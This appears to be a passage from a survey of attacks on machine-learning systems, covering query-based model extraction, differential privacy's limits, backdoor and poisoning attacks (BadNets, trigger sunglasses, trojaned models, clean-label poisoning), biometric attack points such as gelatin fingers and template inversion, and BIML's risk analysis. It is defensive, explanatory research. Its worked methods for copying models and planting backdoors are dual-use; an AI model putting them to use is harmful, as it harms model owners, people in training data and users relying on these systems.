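Some model owners charge for each query, so a customer who can copy the model no longer has to pay. Tramèr and colleagues studied attackers who use queries to try to build a model that gives the same answers as the target, including its mistakes. They attacked models they had trained through their own accounts with Amazon and BigML, a smaller service.

Logistic regression is the easiest target. Given an input x with d features, it returns a probability p that depends on d weights, w, and a bias, β:

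p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)), which rearranges to log [p / (1 − p)] = w·x + β

The attacker chooses x and sees p, so each query gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns. If the inputs are linearly independent, d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns.

Suppose a logistic regression model has two features. For the input (0, 0) it returns 0.269, so the log-odds are log(0.269/0.731) = −1, which is the intercept β. For (1, 0) it returns 0.731, which has log-odds of +1, so the first weight is 2. For (0, 1) it returns 0.182, which has log-odds of −1.5, so the second weight is −0.5. An attacker can therefore copy the whole model with three queries, however many records it was trained on.

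In Tramèr and colleagues' local tests, this attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's prices that would have cost less than ten cents. Other kinds of model took more queries:

| Target | Queries | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 100% |
| Amazon, logistic regression, census data | 1,485 | 100% |
| BigML, decision tree, credit data | 1,150 | 100% |
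| BigML, decision tree, survey about steak | 4,013 | 100% |
| Local neural network with 2,225 parameters | 1,112 | 98.17% |
| The same network | 11,125 | 99.96% |

A neural network's equations are not linear, so the attacker searches for parameters that fit the model's answers and may end up with an imperfect copy. Decision trees need a different method because they give the same confidence score to every input that ends at the same leaf. The attacker therefore uses the score to identify the leaf, and varies one feature at a time to find where the score changes.

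Equation-solving's two main weaknesses are that the attacker has to know the target's architecture, as *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out, and needs the probabilities it returns. Papernot and colleagues wrote that the approach does not scale to services that return only labels. Withholding probabilities does not prevent copying, though, because Tramèr and colleagues had other attacks that needed only labels. These reached over 99% agreement with the target for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

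One of these label-only attacks extends Lowd and Meek's 2005 algorithm. The spammer in that work needed only one message that the filter would accept and that stayed close to the original spam, whereas an extraction attack has to reproduce the target model's answers across the whole input space.

The two goals also require different information. Doubling every weight and the bias of a logistic regression leaves its labels unchanged but makes its probabilities more extreme. An evader needs only the position of the boundary, which stays the same, while someone who wants to resell the model's probabilities also needs the scale of the weights.

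### Whose secret is it?

When Huang and colleagues added privacy to the Berkeley taxonomy in 2011, they defined it by harm to the system's users. That definition fits membership inference well but the theft of a company's model poorly. Papernot and colleagues' survey, which sorted attacks by the attacker's goals and capabilities, covered both attacks. Its introduction defines confidentiality as covering the model as well as its training data. Its threat model adds privacy as a fourth goal alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability, but discusses it together with confidentiality.

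In its table of attacks on trained models, everything that takes information comes under the single heading "Privacy", which has three columns:

| Attack | Column | Who loses a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues' membership inference | Membership | A person in the training data |
| Fredrikson and colleagues' warfarin attack | Training data extraction | A patient, whether or not in the training data |
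| Ateniese and colleagues' property inference | Training data extraction | The owner of the data set |
| Tramèr and colleagues' equation-solving | Model extraction | The owner of the model |

Merging the two goals made practical sense because most of these attackers use the same query interface, and a copied model can help an attacker learn about the training data. Reconstructing all 40 faces in the 2015 data set by queries alone would take around 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues instead copied the model with 41,216 queries, then inverted the copy without querying the target again.

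Kernel logistic regression, a less common method, stores some training examples among its parameters, and Tramèr and colleagues extracted recognisable handwritten digits from one such model. Shokri and colleagues objected that this is specific to that type of model, and that all handwritten 1s look alike, so an extracted 1 will resemble the training images whether or not it was one of them.

The merged heading hides that the victims may have opposing interests. A company might publish its model freely and still harm the patients whose records it used, or keep the parameters secret while the model's answers reveal who those patients were. The middle column's name is also too broad, since neither attack listed there recovers a complete training record. Researchers later extracted actual training text from language models, which fits the name much better.

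### What differential privacy covers

Membership inference is the only one of these attacks that the researchers had a general guarantee against. Differential privacy, the defence that Huang and colleagues had favoured, ensures that changing one training record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Papernot and colleagues give a relaxed version that allows a small failure rate, δ. Yeom and colleagues proved that when δ is zero, an attacker's membership advantage cannot exceed e^ε − 1. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.105, so the attacker is right at most about 55% of the time in their game. The bound holds for any attack that uses the model, including ones not yet invented.

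At ε = 0.69, the bound on the attacker's advantage reaches 1 and no longer limits the attack, but the definition of differential privacy still does. The definition restricts how often the attacker can correctly answer "not a member" as well as "member", and combining the two restrictions gives a limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). This limit is 0.33 at ε = 0.69 but 0.99 at ε = 5, so a differentially private model can have almost no guaranteed protection against membership inference.

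Developers can add the necessary noise to the data, to the quantity that training minimises or to the parameters as they change. Too much noise makes the model inaccurate, and Papernot and colleagues noted that the right amount is hard to choose because, for most interesting methods, nobody knows how much one record can change the model. If developers add noise to the model's answers instead, they must add more as the number of queries grows.

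Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about the population. A differentially private warfarin model can still capture the link between gene and dose, because that link does not depend on any one patient's record.

Differential privacy also does not hide the general make-up of a training set. Ateniese and colleagues trained a traffic classifier with a differentially private version of k-means, an algorithm that groups records around central points. The positions of these points still showed whether the training data included traffic to Google. This result is consistent with the definition of differential privacy, which compares training sets that differ in one record, although Ateniese and colleagues presented it as a failure. For sets that differ in k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and 100 records, that is about 22,000, which is too large to be a practical limit. The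 training sets in their study differed in far more than 100 records.

Training with differential privacy does not protect a model from extraction. It is meant to protect the training records even from someone who can see every parameter, so it does not keep the parameters secret. If a logistic regression has 100 weights and returns exact probabilities, an attacker can copy it with 101 queries, however much noise its developers added during training.

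## Backdoors as a separate category

A backdoor attack, which some researchers call a trojan, makes a model behave normally except when a chosen trigger is present, such as a sticker on a road sign or a particular pair of glasses. In 2017, three groups of researchers showed that an attacker can hide wrong answers in a neural network this way. The malicious training algorithm that Yeom and colleagues described similarly hides information about training records in a model that seems normal.

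A backdoor need not reduce a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Suppose a linear classifier gives a picture one score per digit and picks the highest, and one corner pixel is dark (0) in every ordinary picture. The weights on that pixel then have no effect on ordinary pictures, however large they are, so testing on those pictures cannot reveal a backdoor that uses the pixel. For example, suppose a picture of a 3 scores 9 as a 3 and 2 as an 8. If the weight linking the corner pixel to the 8 is 20, setting the pixel to 1 raises the score for 8 to 22, and the classifier labels the picture an 8.

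### A trainer the user cannot trust

Training a deep network can take weeks on many processors, so many users pay someone else to do it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied what a dishonest trainer could do. The user specifies the network's architecture, sends it to the trainer with the training data, and receives the trained weights. The user measures accuracy on validation data that the trainer has never seen and rejects the model if accuracy is too low. The trainer can add training examples, change the settings or even set weights by hand, but cannot change the architecture, which rules out simply attaching a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first.

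On MNIST digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues copied training pictures, gave the copies this pixel and a wrong label, and added them to the training set. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.9% of pictures with the trigger got the attacker's label. The network's first layer had developed filters that responded to the trigger.

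They then attacked a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The stickers were meant to make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Picture of a bomb | Picture of a flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
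| Stop signs with the sticker classified as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues considered the averages close enough to pass validation. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points with the bomb trigger, so a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

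A user may also download a trained network and retrain only its last layers for a new task, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained it on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network retrained from one without a backdoor, so the backdoor had survived, but only weakly. When they multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version.

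### A backdoor planted through data alone

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, such as an insider on a company's data collection team. This attacker knows neither the model nor the existing training data and can only add a few images. The target was a face recogniser trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

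The attacker takes photographs of various people, adds the trigger and labels them all as the person to be impersonated. With 57 such images in its training data, each with the same purple sunglasses pasted on, the model identified around 90% of other faces in those sunglasses as the chosen person. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed.

An attacker can also make the trigger faint in the training images, where somebody might notice it, and stronger later. Chen and colleagues blended a trigger pattern k into a picture x:

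x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

The value α is the pattern's weight when it is blended into a picture. A pixel that is 100 in the picture and 200 in the pattern becomes 120 at α = 0.2 and 150 at α = 0.5. With a pattern of random noise, 115 training images at α = 0.2 gave a success rate of 97.4% on later pictures at α = 0.5. Faint black-framed glasses in 57 training images gave a success rate of only 7.25%. In a test with real sunglasses and five volunteers, 40 poisoned images were enough for complete success with two volunteers, but even 200 were not enough with the other three.

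The attack's 57 images are less than 0.01% of the training set, but the average person in the data had about 470 images, so the 57 would be roughly one in nine of those filed under the victim's name. Because they show other people, a reviewer who looked through that one person's images would have a good chance of noticing them, even if the trigger itself was invisible.

### Altering a finished model

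The third attacker arrives after training. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues described someone who downloads a published model, alters it and republishes it, without ever having its training data. They presented the work at a security conference in 2018, after Liu and colleagues had issued it as a technical report in 2017. The attack has three steps:

1. Choose the trigger's shape and position, and find a neuron inside the network that this part of the input strongly affects. Adjust the pixels within the shape until the neuron responds as strongly as possible.
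2. Make substitute training data. For each person a face recogniser knows, start with an average face and adjust it until the model is confident that it shows that person. This is much like the 2015 model inversion attack on faces.
3. Retrain the later layers on pairs of images. One is a substitute image with its own label, and the other is the same image with the trigger and the attacker's label.

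The attack reduced a face recogniser's accuracy from 75.4% to 72.8%. The trigger worked on 95.5% of faces from the original data and on every face from another collection. The attack also worked every time on a speech recogniser and an age estimator. On a model that judges whether a sentence is positive, a trigger of five words in sequence worked about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues wrote that they could alter a very complex model within a day, but by their own timings, making the substitute data for the face recogniser took 5,000 minutes on a laptop, or about three and a half days.

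Chen et al. and Liu et al. both presented their attacks as new. The idea was somewhat older, since *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) cites a 2013 article by Geigel called "Neural network trojan".

### Why the older classes fitted badly

In the Berkeley taxonomy, a backdoor is a causative attack, usually on integrity. The group's 2011 game let the attacker coordinate changes to the training data with changes to later inputs. But in most poisoning attacks of that period, the later input needed no special preparation. For example, an attacker who had poisoned a network monitor with chaff could then send an ordinary flood of traffic. A backdoor has no effect until somebody presents the trigger, so it also needs a step that resembles evasion.

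The 2011 game also assumes that the defender chooses and runs the learning algorithm. In outsourced training the attacker runs it, and in the attack by Liu and colleagues the defender may never train anything. Gu and colleagues pointed out that earlier research usually assumed that the attacker controlled only part of the data, which was reasonable when models took little computation to train and few people outsourced the work.

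Backdoor attacks also differ from evasion, in which the attacker has to find a change that an honestly trained model gets wrong. A backdoor attacker instead makes the model respond to a trigger. Chen and colleagues used shop-bought glasses that anybody could wear as a trigger, and contrasted them with an earlier evasion attack that needed specially made glasses for each person. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to treat inputs with certain features differently.

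### Targeted poisoning without a trigger

The need for a trigger can also be a weakness. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email but can't add a trigger to the competitor's messages. Similarly, guards at a staffed entrance may not let a visitor wear odd accessories that could serve as triggers.

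Shafahi and colleagues' attack leaves the target input t unaltered and needs no control over labels. It starts with a base image b from the class that the attacker wants the model to choose, and looks for a poison image x that minimises:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the network's internal description of an image, taken just before its final layer. The first term keeps the poison's description close to the target's, and the second keeps the poison looking like the base image to a person. If b is a dog and t is a fish, a human labeller will correctly label the poison "dog". Retraining then moves the decision boundary to put the poison on the dog side, and the target fish ends up there too because its description is close to the poison's.

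One poison image was enough in all 1,099 attempts on a classifier of dogs and fish, and average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points from 99.5%. This set-up favoured the attacker because only the final layer was retrained, and it had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every example, including the poison. When all layers were retrained, the network learned to tell a single poison from the target. The attack then needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target laid over it, and succeeded about 60% of the time in one test. That network started from pretrained weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first clean-label success against deep networks trained from scratch.

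The 2008 study of SpamBayes already included targeted poisoning without a trigger, in a focused attack meant to make the filter block a competitor's bid. Shafahi and colleagues cited the study as an example of older poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, in contrast to their own work. Their new contributions were using poisoned examples with correct labels and attacking deep networks.

The three kinds of attack differ as follows:

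| | Indiscriminate poisoning | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Training data | Training data, chosen to affect particular inputs | Training data, the training process or the finished model |
| What the attack needs at test time | Any ordinary input | The chosen input, unaltered | An input with the trigger |
| What the victim can observe | Accuracy falls on ordinary test data | Accuracy hardly changes, but the chosen input gets a wrong answer | Accuracy hardly changes, but inputs with the trigger get wrong answers |
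| Example | Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | Shafahi and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |

One of Chen and colleagues' attacks fits both of the last two columns. They added five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph to the training data, labelled as somebody else, and the model then misidentified that photograph and new noisy copies of it every time. They called this a backdoor with the face as its key. The attack fits the definition of targeted poisoning equally well, because nobody has to add anything to the face.

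### A kind of poisoning or a class of its own?

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) treated backdoors as a separate class. It described conventional poisoning as an untargeted attack that lowers a model's overall accuracy, whereas a backdoor preserves accuracy and usually produces an answer the attacker has chosen. It also listed six ways an attacker can introduce a backdoor: the code of machine-learning software, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative training among many parties, and tampering after deployment. Only some of these involve planting data in someone else's training set.

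*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) instead lists backdoors as one of three kinds of poisoning, alongside indiscriminate and targeted attacks. It can do so because it defines poisoning to include control over the learning process, as in outsourced training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) divides attacks by when the attacker has to act. Attacks in its first group need access only during training, while backdoors need access to both training and test inputs.

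Gao and colleagues' definition of poisoning is too narrow, because it leaves out targeted attacks such as the one by Shafahi and colleagues. The broader definition covers those attacks and all three of the 2017 backdoor attacks. It fits less well when an attacker edits a finished model's weights directly, which involves no training. Much of the disagreement disappears if "poisoning" refers to the attacker's method and "backdoor" to the result, because an attack can then be either or both.

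### What it means for defence

A company that thinks of backdoors only as poisoned data will protect its data. This makes sense if it trains its own models, though simple checks may not be enough. Chen and colleagues removed the 5% of training images farthest from the average, but this removed none of the poisoned ones. The RONI defence, which rejects training data that lowers accuracy, would probably also miss the poisoned images, because they do harm only when the trigger is present.

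Someone who outsources training gains little from checking the data, since a dishonest trainer can add poisoned examples after receiving it. Goldblum and colleagues note that training with differential privacy gives some resistance to poisoning, because it limits the effect a few records can have on the model. But the user has to trust the trainer to apply it. The user therefore has to inspect the model itself, and Gao and colleagues list methods for doing this before deployment and while the model is running. They found that no single defence could stop every kind of backdoor.

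Defenders can also look for a backdoor's trigger by screening incoming pictures for suspicious patches. This does not work against targeted poisoning such as a clean-label attack, where the target is an ordinary picture with nothing added.

Gu and colleagues recommended trusted sources and digital signatures for downloaded models. They found that 22 description pages linked from the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection, had no hash, a code for checking whether a file has changed. Another model's file did not match its listed hash, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one its publisher described, so it does not protect users if the publisher is the attacker.

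## Locating attacks on a diagram of the whole system, 2001–2020

Gao and colleagues listed backdoors by where an attacker can introduce them. Researchers in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, had been classifying attacks by location since 2001. They started with a diagram of the system and asked what an attacker could do at each part. Researchers can also use this method to find attacks that have nothing to do with learning.

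### Eight points on a fingerprint system

A fingerprint system has four main parts. A sensor takes an image of the finger, and a feature extractor reduces the image to a few measurements, such as the positions where ridges end or fork. A template store holds the same kind of measurements for each enrolled user. A matcher calculates a similarity score for the two sets, and the system accepts anyone whose score exceeds a threshold.

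Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), in *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics*, examined security holes in biometric authentication systems and were especially concerned about unattended uses such as online shopping. Their model has eight attack points, one for each of the system's four parts and one for each of the four connections that carry data out of them. The examples below come from *A study on PKI and biometrics* by FIDIS, a European research network on identity.

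| Point | Location | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor | Present an artificial finger |
| 2 | Sensor to feature extractor | Replay a recording of a genuine user's fingerprint |
| 3 | Feature extractor | Make it output values unrelated to the finger on the sensor |
| 4 | Feature extractor to matcher | Replace the measurements with a valid user's |
| 5 | Matcher | Make it report a high score for anyone |
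| 6 | Template store | Add the attacker's template or replace a user's |
| 7 | Template store to matcher | Swap the template on its way to the matcher |
| 8 | Matcher to the door or application | Change "no" to "yes" |

An attack's location indicates how much the attacker has to know. Anyone can walk up to a sensor, but attacking any of the other seven points usually requires some knowledge of the system and access to its inner workings. The location also determines which defences can help. Encryption can protect the connections, but it can't stop a false finger, because the finger is presented to the sensor before there is any data to encrypt.

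Real products do not always match the diagram. Adler's *Biometric System Security* describes door locks whose sensor unit contains the whole system, including the switch that opens the door. An attacker who gets behind the sensor can operate the switch directly. Later researchers drew more detailed diagrams. *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint Biometric System* (Joshi, Mazumdar and Dey, 2018) marks 16 attack points, including one on the software that encrypts templates.

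### Artificial fingers

In 2002, Matsumoto and three other researchers showed that fingerprint readers would accept fingers made of gelatin. Joshi and colleagues report that 11 systems accepted them. FIDIS gives a success rate of 67% to 100% for artificial fingers on commercial systems, citing this work and a study from 2000. The rate depended mostly on the quality of the original print, and a cast of a volunteer's finger worked better than a print lifted from a glass.

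For comparison, FIDIS puts the chance that a fingerprint system accepts an ordinary impostor at about 0.2%. That figure measures security against what Adler calls "zero-effort" attackers, who present their own finger. It doesn't predict how the system will respond to a fake finger made of gelatin.

Biggio and Roli count the gelatin fingers as a precursor of research on evasion, but the fingers work differently from a disguised spam message. A spammer alters the words of a message so that the filter misclassifies it. A good artificial finger has the victim's real ridge pattern, so the matcher is correct to report a match. The mistake is assuming that the pattern comes from its owner's living finger, and a more accurate matcher would not correct it.

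Manufacturers responded with sensors that check for living tissue. FIDIS doubted that these sensors would end the problem, and mentioned a gang of carjackers in Kuala Lumpur who in March 2005 made a driver use his car's fingerprint reader and then cut off his fingertip.

People who want to avoid recognition have an easier task than impostors. According to Adler, they need only change their features enough to confuse the system, for example by wearing make-up or by wetting or abrading their fingers. If a face detector assumes every face has two eyes, covering one may be enough. A similar distinction in deep learning separates attackers who want any wrong answer from those who want a particular one.

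### Rebuilding a face or fingerprint

Manufacturers often claimed that nobody could reconstruct an image from a template. A template is only a few hundred bytes and records measurements rather than the picture, so manufacturers treated it much like the scrambled password a website stores. If they were wrong, a leak of templates would be serious, because a person can change a password but not a fingerprint.

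Adler explains that reconstruction is trivial for most face and iris templates. Many such systems calculate the template y from the image x with a transformation that is approximately linear, y = Hx. An attacker who knows H can estimate the image with its pseudo-inverse, H†, which reverses the transformation as closely as possible:

x̂ = H†y

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightnesses 6 and 4, and the template stores their sum, 10, and their difference, 2. The attacker can then calculate both pixels exactly. If the template stores only the sum, the pseudo-inverse gives 5 and 5. This image differs from the original but has the same template, so the matcher treats the two as identical.

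Fingerprint templates were harder to reverse because they record a list of points. Adler describes a program by Hill that drew line patterns from such a template and kept the one with the best match score. The drawings did not look like fingerprints, but the matching software accepted them.

An attacker who cannot read the template may still be able to use the matcher's scores, a method that Adler studied. The attacker submits an arbitrary image, makes a small change, and keeps the change if the score rises. If the first image scores 20 and the threshold is 80, the attacker can repeat this until the score reaches 80. If the system returned only "yes" or "no", it would return "no" until the image passed, and the attacker could not tell which changes had helped. The 2015 model inversion attack on faces also searches for an image that raises a score, but that score comes from a classifier's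 trained parameters rather than one person's stored template.

In *Vulnerabilities in biometric encryption systems*, Adler considered systems designed to reveal nothing of this kind. They lock a secret code with a person's biometric image, and only a sufficiently similar image should release it. But two images of the same finger are never identical, so the system has to tolerate differences. If an image that narrowly fails reveals a little about the right one, an attacker can collect this information over many attempts. Adler's early analysis suggested that this attack was possible.

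### Evasion and poisoning on the same diagram

Biggio and other researchers later reinterpreted the attack points in terms of adversarial machine learning. Wearing a disguise in front of the sensor is evasion in problem space, because the attacker has to make a physical object that produces the right measurements. At point 4, the attacker can write the measurements directly, which avoids the inverse feature-mapping problem that made malware attacks difficult but requires access to the system's internals.

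Poisoning is a threat to systems that update their templates, for example to allow for ageing. Suppose that a template is the average of a user's last ten accepted images, and the system accepts any image within a distance of 1 from that average. The attacker's face is at a distance of 3. The attacker starts with a fake that resembles the victim and is just close enough to be accepted, then presents a series of fakes that gradually look more like the attacker. Each fake moves the average by 0.1 if it replaces an image at the current average. After 20 fakes the average has moved by 2, so the attacker's own face is at a distance of 1 and the system accepts it without a disguise.

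This is the same attack as on the centroid anomaly detector, but there the attacker needed 2,000 points to move an average of 1,000 points the same distance. A template based on ten images is much quicker to poison. However, the victim may notice, because the system starts rejecting the victim's own face once the average has moved more than 1. Any genuine images it accepts before then also pull the average back.

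The fakes enter at the sensor, but the damage occurs in the template store. Protecting the store only against intruders will not prevent this attack, since the system makes the changes itself.

Adler describes two other ways to corrupt a system through ordinary enrolment. Some systems lower their threshold after someone enrols many poor-quality images, which lets in more impostors. Others calculate a shared threshold from the differences between all enrolled users, so an attacker can shift it by enrolling specially made samples. Adler discusses the first under denial of service and the second under attacks on the matcher, but both would be causative attacks in the Berkeley taxonomy.

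### A diagram for any learning system

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group in Virginia, applied the same approach to machine learning in general. Gary McGraw, one of its founders, had spent most of his career in software security. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020), McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues divided a generic learning system into nine components and showed how they correspond to the parts of Google's translation system. The last column below gives the number of risks they listed for each component.

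| Component | In Google's translation system | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | Wikipedia, news sites and internal collections | 13 |
| Dataset assembly | Pairing sentences and splitting words into pieces | 8 |
| Datasets | Training set and test set | 7 |
| Learning algorithm | The networks that learn to encode and decode sentences | 11 |
| Evaluation | Automatic scores for translation quality | 7 |
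| Inputs | Sentences to translate | 5 |
| Model | Millions of trained parameters | 5 |
| Inference algorithm | Google Translate, the service people use | 6 |
| Outputs | Translated sentences | 7 |

An architectural risk analysis looks for weaknesses in a system's design rather than mistakes in individual lines of code. The group first reviewed research papers, then examined each component in turn for anything that could go wrong and suggested controls for some of the risks. Finally, it considered the system as a whole and added ten risks that arise between components or across several of them. In one, an error in the model's output spreads unnoticed through a larger decision process.

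The published total is 78 risks, but the 69 in the table and the ten system-wide risks add up to 79, probably because two risks of the inference algorithm are both numbered 3. *The Top 10 Risks of Machine Learning Security* (2020) attributes all 78 to the nine components, although ten of the listed risks are system-wide.

McGraw and colleagues chose these as the ten most important:

1. **Adversarial examples**
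2. **Data poisoning**
3. **Online system manipulation:** an attacker gradually misleads a system that keeps learning while in use.
4. **Transfer learning attack:** a pretrained model contains hidden behaviour that affects systems built on it.
5. **Data confidentiality:** an attacker extracts sensitive training data from the model.
6. **Data trustworthiness:** the sources or sensors are unreliable.
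7. **Reproducibility:** nobody can repeat a reported result, so people trust it too much.
8. **Overfitting**
9. **Encoding integrity:** the way engineers process the data biases the model.
10. **Output integrity:** an attacker changes the model's answers before they reach the user.

### Raw data, risk by risk

McGraw and colleagues considered data the most important part of a learning system to secure, and raw data has the longest list of risks. They did not mark which of these involve an attacker, but their descriptions usually make it clear:

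| Risk | What can go wrong | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Data confidentiality | The trained model's answers reveal sensitive records | Yes |
| Trustworthiness | Someone tampers with a source, or the source changes or disappears | No, but possible |
| Storage | The wrong people have access to the data | Yes |
| Legal | The data include copyrighted material, or a record that the law requires the owner to delete | No |
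| Encoding integrity | The data do not represent the problem, as in a badly designed collection of faces | No |
| Representation | Image compression discards details that the model needs | No |
| Text encoding | The system expects one character format and receives another | No, but possible |
| Looping | The model trains on its own output | No |
| Data entanglement | Another team changes the format of a shared source | No |
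| Metadata | The model relies on facts about a file instead of its content | No, but possible |
| Time | Data arrive late because of network delays | No, but possible |
| Sensor | A sensor fails, or someone blinds it | No, but possible |
| Utility | Badly chosen data lead to a wrong conclusion about the method | No |

The metadata risk shows how such a fault can pass unnoticed. Suppose a developer gives an image classifier the camera information stored with each picture. If all the dog pictures are high-resolution stock photographs and most of the cat pictures come from Facebook, the model can tell them apart from that information alone. It will do well on test pictures from the same two sources and fail on a stock photograph of a cat.

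McGraw and colleagues' example of looping is Google Translate, whose early versions supposedly trained on web pages it had translated itself. They call this a rumour when describing the risk but state it as fact when describing the control, which is to look for loops in the data and avoid them.

They suggest five general controls for raw data, such as checking it for outliers and recording changes. Only four of the 13 risks have their own control. For example, the control for the sensor risk is to use several sensors with overlapping data.

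In 2020, *Threat Model Thursday*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, used the same component to criticise the list. Storage and confidentiality seem to overlap, since insecure storage is an obvious way to lose confidential data. The list also mixes things an attacker does, things that go wrong, and consequences. Several names are confusing, such as "trustworthiness" for tampering and "encoding integrity" for the choice of data.

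### Design flaws and attacks

McGraw and colleagues distinguish an attacker's deliberate actions from design flaws, which engineers introduce by mistake. They describe an attack as exploiting several risks in a coordinated way. For example, an attacker might exploit a public data source, a system that keeps learning and a team that never checks its results, each of which is a weakness even if no one attacks.

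Attack taxonomies start from an adversary's goals, so they leave out faults that no adversary causes. Someone who works through a diagram of the system and asks what can go wrong at each component will find both attacks and these faults. For example, one system-wide risk is that a detector gives so many false alarms that people start to ignore it. In the Berkeley taxonomy, this is an availability violation if an attacker causes it, but poor training data can also cause it.

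The distinction also affects which defense works. Limiting queries may stop someone from extracting a model, but it does not protect a classifier that relies on camera input. Correcting a flaw can also stop attacks. For example, reducing overfitting made membership inference less successful against Shokri and colleagues' shopping model.

McGraw and colleagues classified attacks separately, using a taxonomy that the institute had published in May 2019. It sorts them by what the attacker does and which part of the system the attack affects:

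| | Data | Input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Poisoning | Evasion, including adversarial examples | Publishing a model with a backdoor |
| Extraction | Membership and property inference | Recovering a secret input from the output | Copying the model |

This grid corrects one problem in Papernot and colleagues' survey, which classified the warfarin attack as "training data extraction". McGraw and colleagues call it input extraction, which is more accurate because the attacker infers one of the model's inputs. They put the reconstruction of faces from a recognition model in the same cell, but it fits less well there because the attacker recovers a typical image of a person rather than a picture someone submitted.

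Backdoors fall into two cells of the grid. Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor through training images, which is data manipulation, while Liu and colleagues planted one by altering a finished model. The grid has no row for availability, and denial of service appears instead among the system-wide risks.

### Coverage, testing and use

The biometric scheme covers a system in operation, and every point on it requires an attacker. The BIML analysis also covers data collection, training and evaluation, so it includes many faults that are already present when a system goes into use. However, it covers the connections between components less fully. Half of the biometric attack points are on connections, whereas BIML covers tampering with data in transit mainly in one system-wide risk and one output risk. The Shostack + Friends Blog review pointed out that an analysis of data flows would have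 reduced the overlap between risks but added repetition.

The biometric attacks are easier to test, because a laboratory can make 100 artificial fingers and count how many the fingerprint sensor accepts. A 2008 document from Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, gives worked examples of fingerprint attacks that start from a print left on the sensor, a mould, a flat image or a stored template. Joshi and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 75% of attempts with fingers made from stored templates succeeded.

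Some of the BIML risks have equally clear tests. A developer can check for the metadata problem by removing the camera information and measuring accuracy again. But nobody can test a single product for the risk that its failures will erode public trust in machine learning.

An engineer can use the eight biometric points as a checklist. The BIML list takes longer to apply, because the engineer has to match its nine components to a real system and then decide which risks matter. McGraw and colleagues intended it for machine-learning engineers, security staff and people who specialize in both fields. The review described the work as an analysis rather than a tool for carrying one out. According to the review, the document would probably best suit those who specialize in both fields, which could be tested by watching people use it.

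### Expert judgement without frequencies

The BIML report does not estimate how often its risks occur or how much damage they cause. The top ten are the risks McGraw and colleagues believed were most important, and they give no method another group could use to reach the same list. They put adversarial examples first, although they also wrote that the subject received so much attention that it crowded out other risks, and that data were the most important thing to secure.

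McGraw and colleagues based their case for the approach on the history of software security. In the 1990s, companies waited for hackers to find bugs and then fixed them one by one, which did little to make the next program safer. They saw the same pattern in the publicity around each new attack on machine learning. They argued that nobody can defend against every possible attack, but a well-designed system will resist some that nobody has thought of yet.

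Past frequencies would also predict attacks poorly, because attackers change their methods, as spammers did. This defence is weaker for design flaws such as overfitting and mislabelled data, which do not adapt to countermeasures. Researchers could measure how often these flaws occur in real projects, and the results would probably help predict how often they will occur in future ones. The argument from software security supports examining a system's design, but it does not show that reproducibility belongs in the top ten and looping does not.

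Attack trees, which Adler recommends for biometric systems, make part of this judgement explicit. An analyst writes down the attacker's goal, the ways of achieving it and what each one requires, then estimates the costs. Suppose an attacker can get through a door only with a false finger or a false template. The finger costs $50 ($20 for a usable print and $30 for materials), while the template requires a $5,000 bribe. The finger is cheaper, so the sensor needs attention first. The costs are still estimates, but other people can challenge each one separately.

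### The 2024 analysis of language models

In January 2024, BIML published a second analysis, which adapted the 78 risks to large language models and identified 81. It kept all nine components but placed four of them (dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation) inside what the group calls a black box, because the company that builds the model controls them. Someone who builds a product on such a model can see and influence only the other five.

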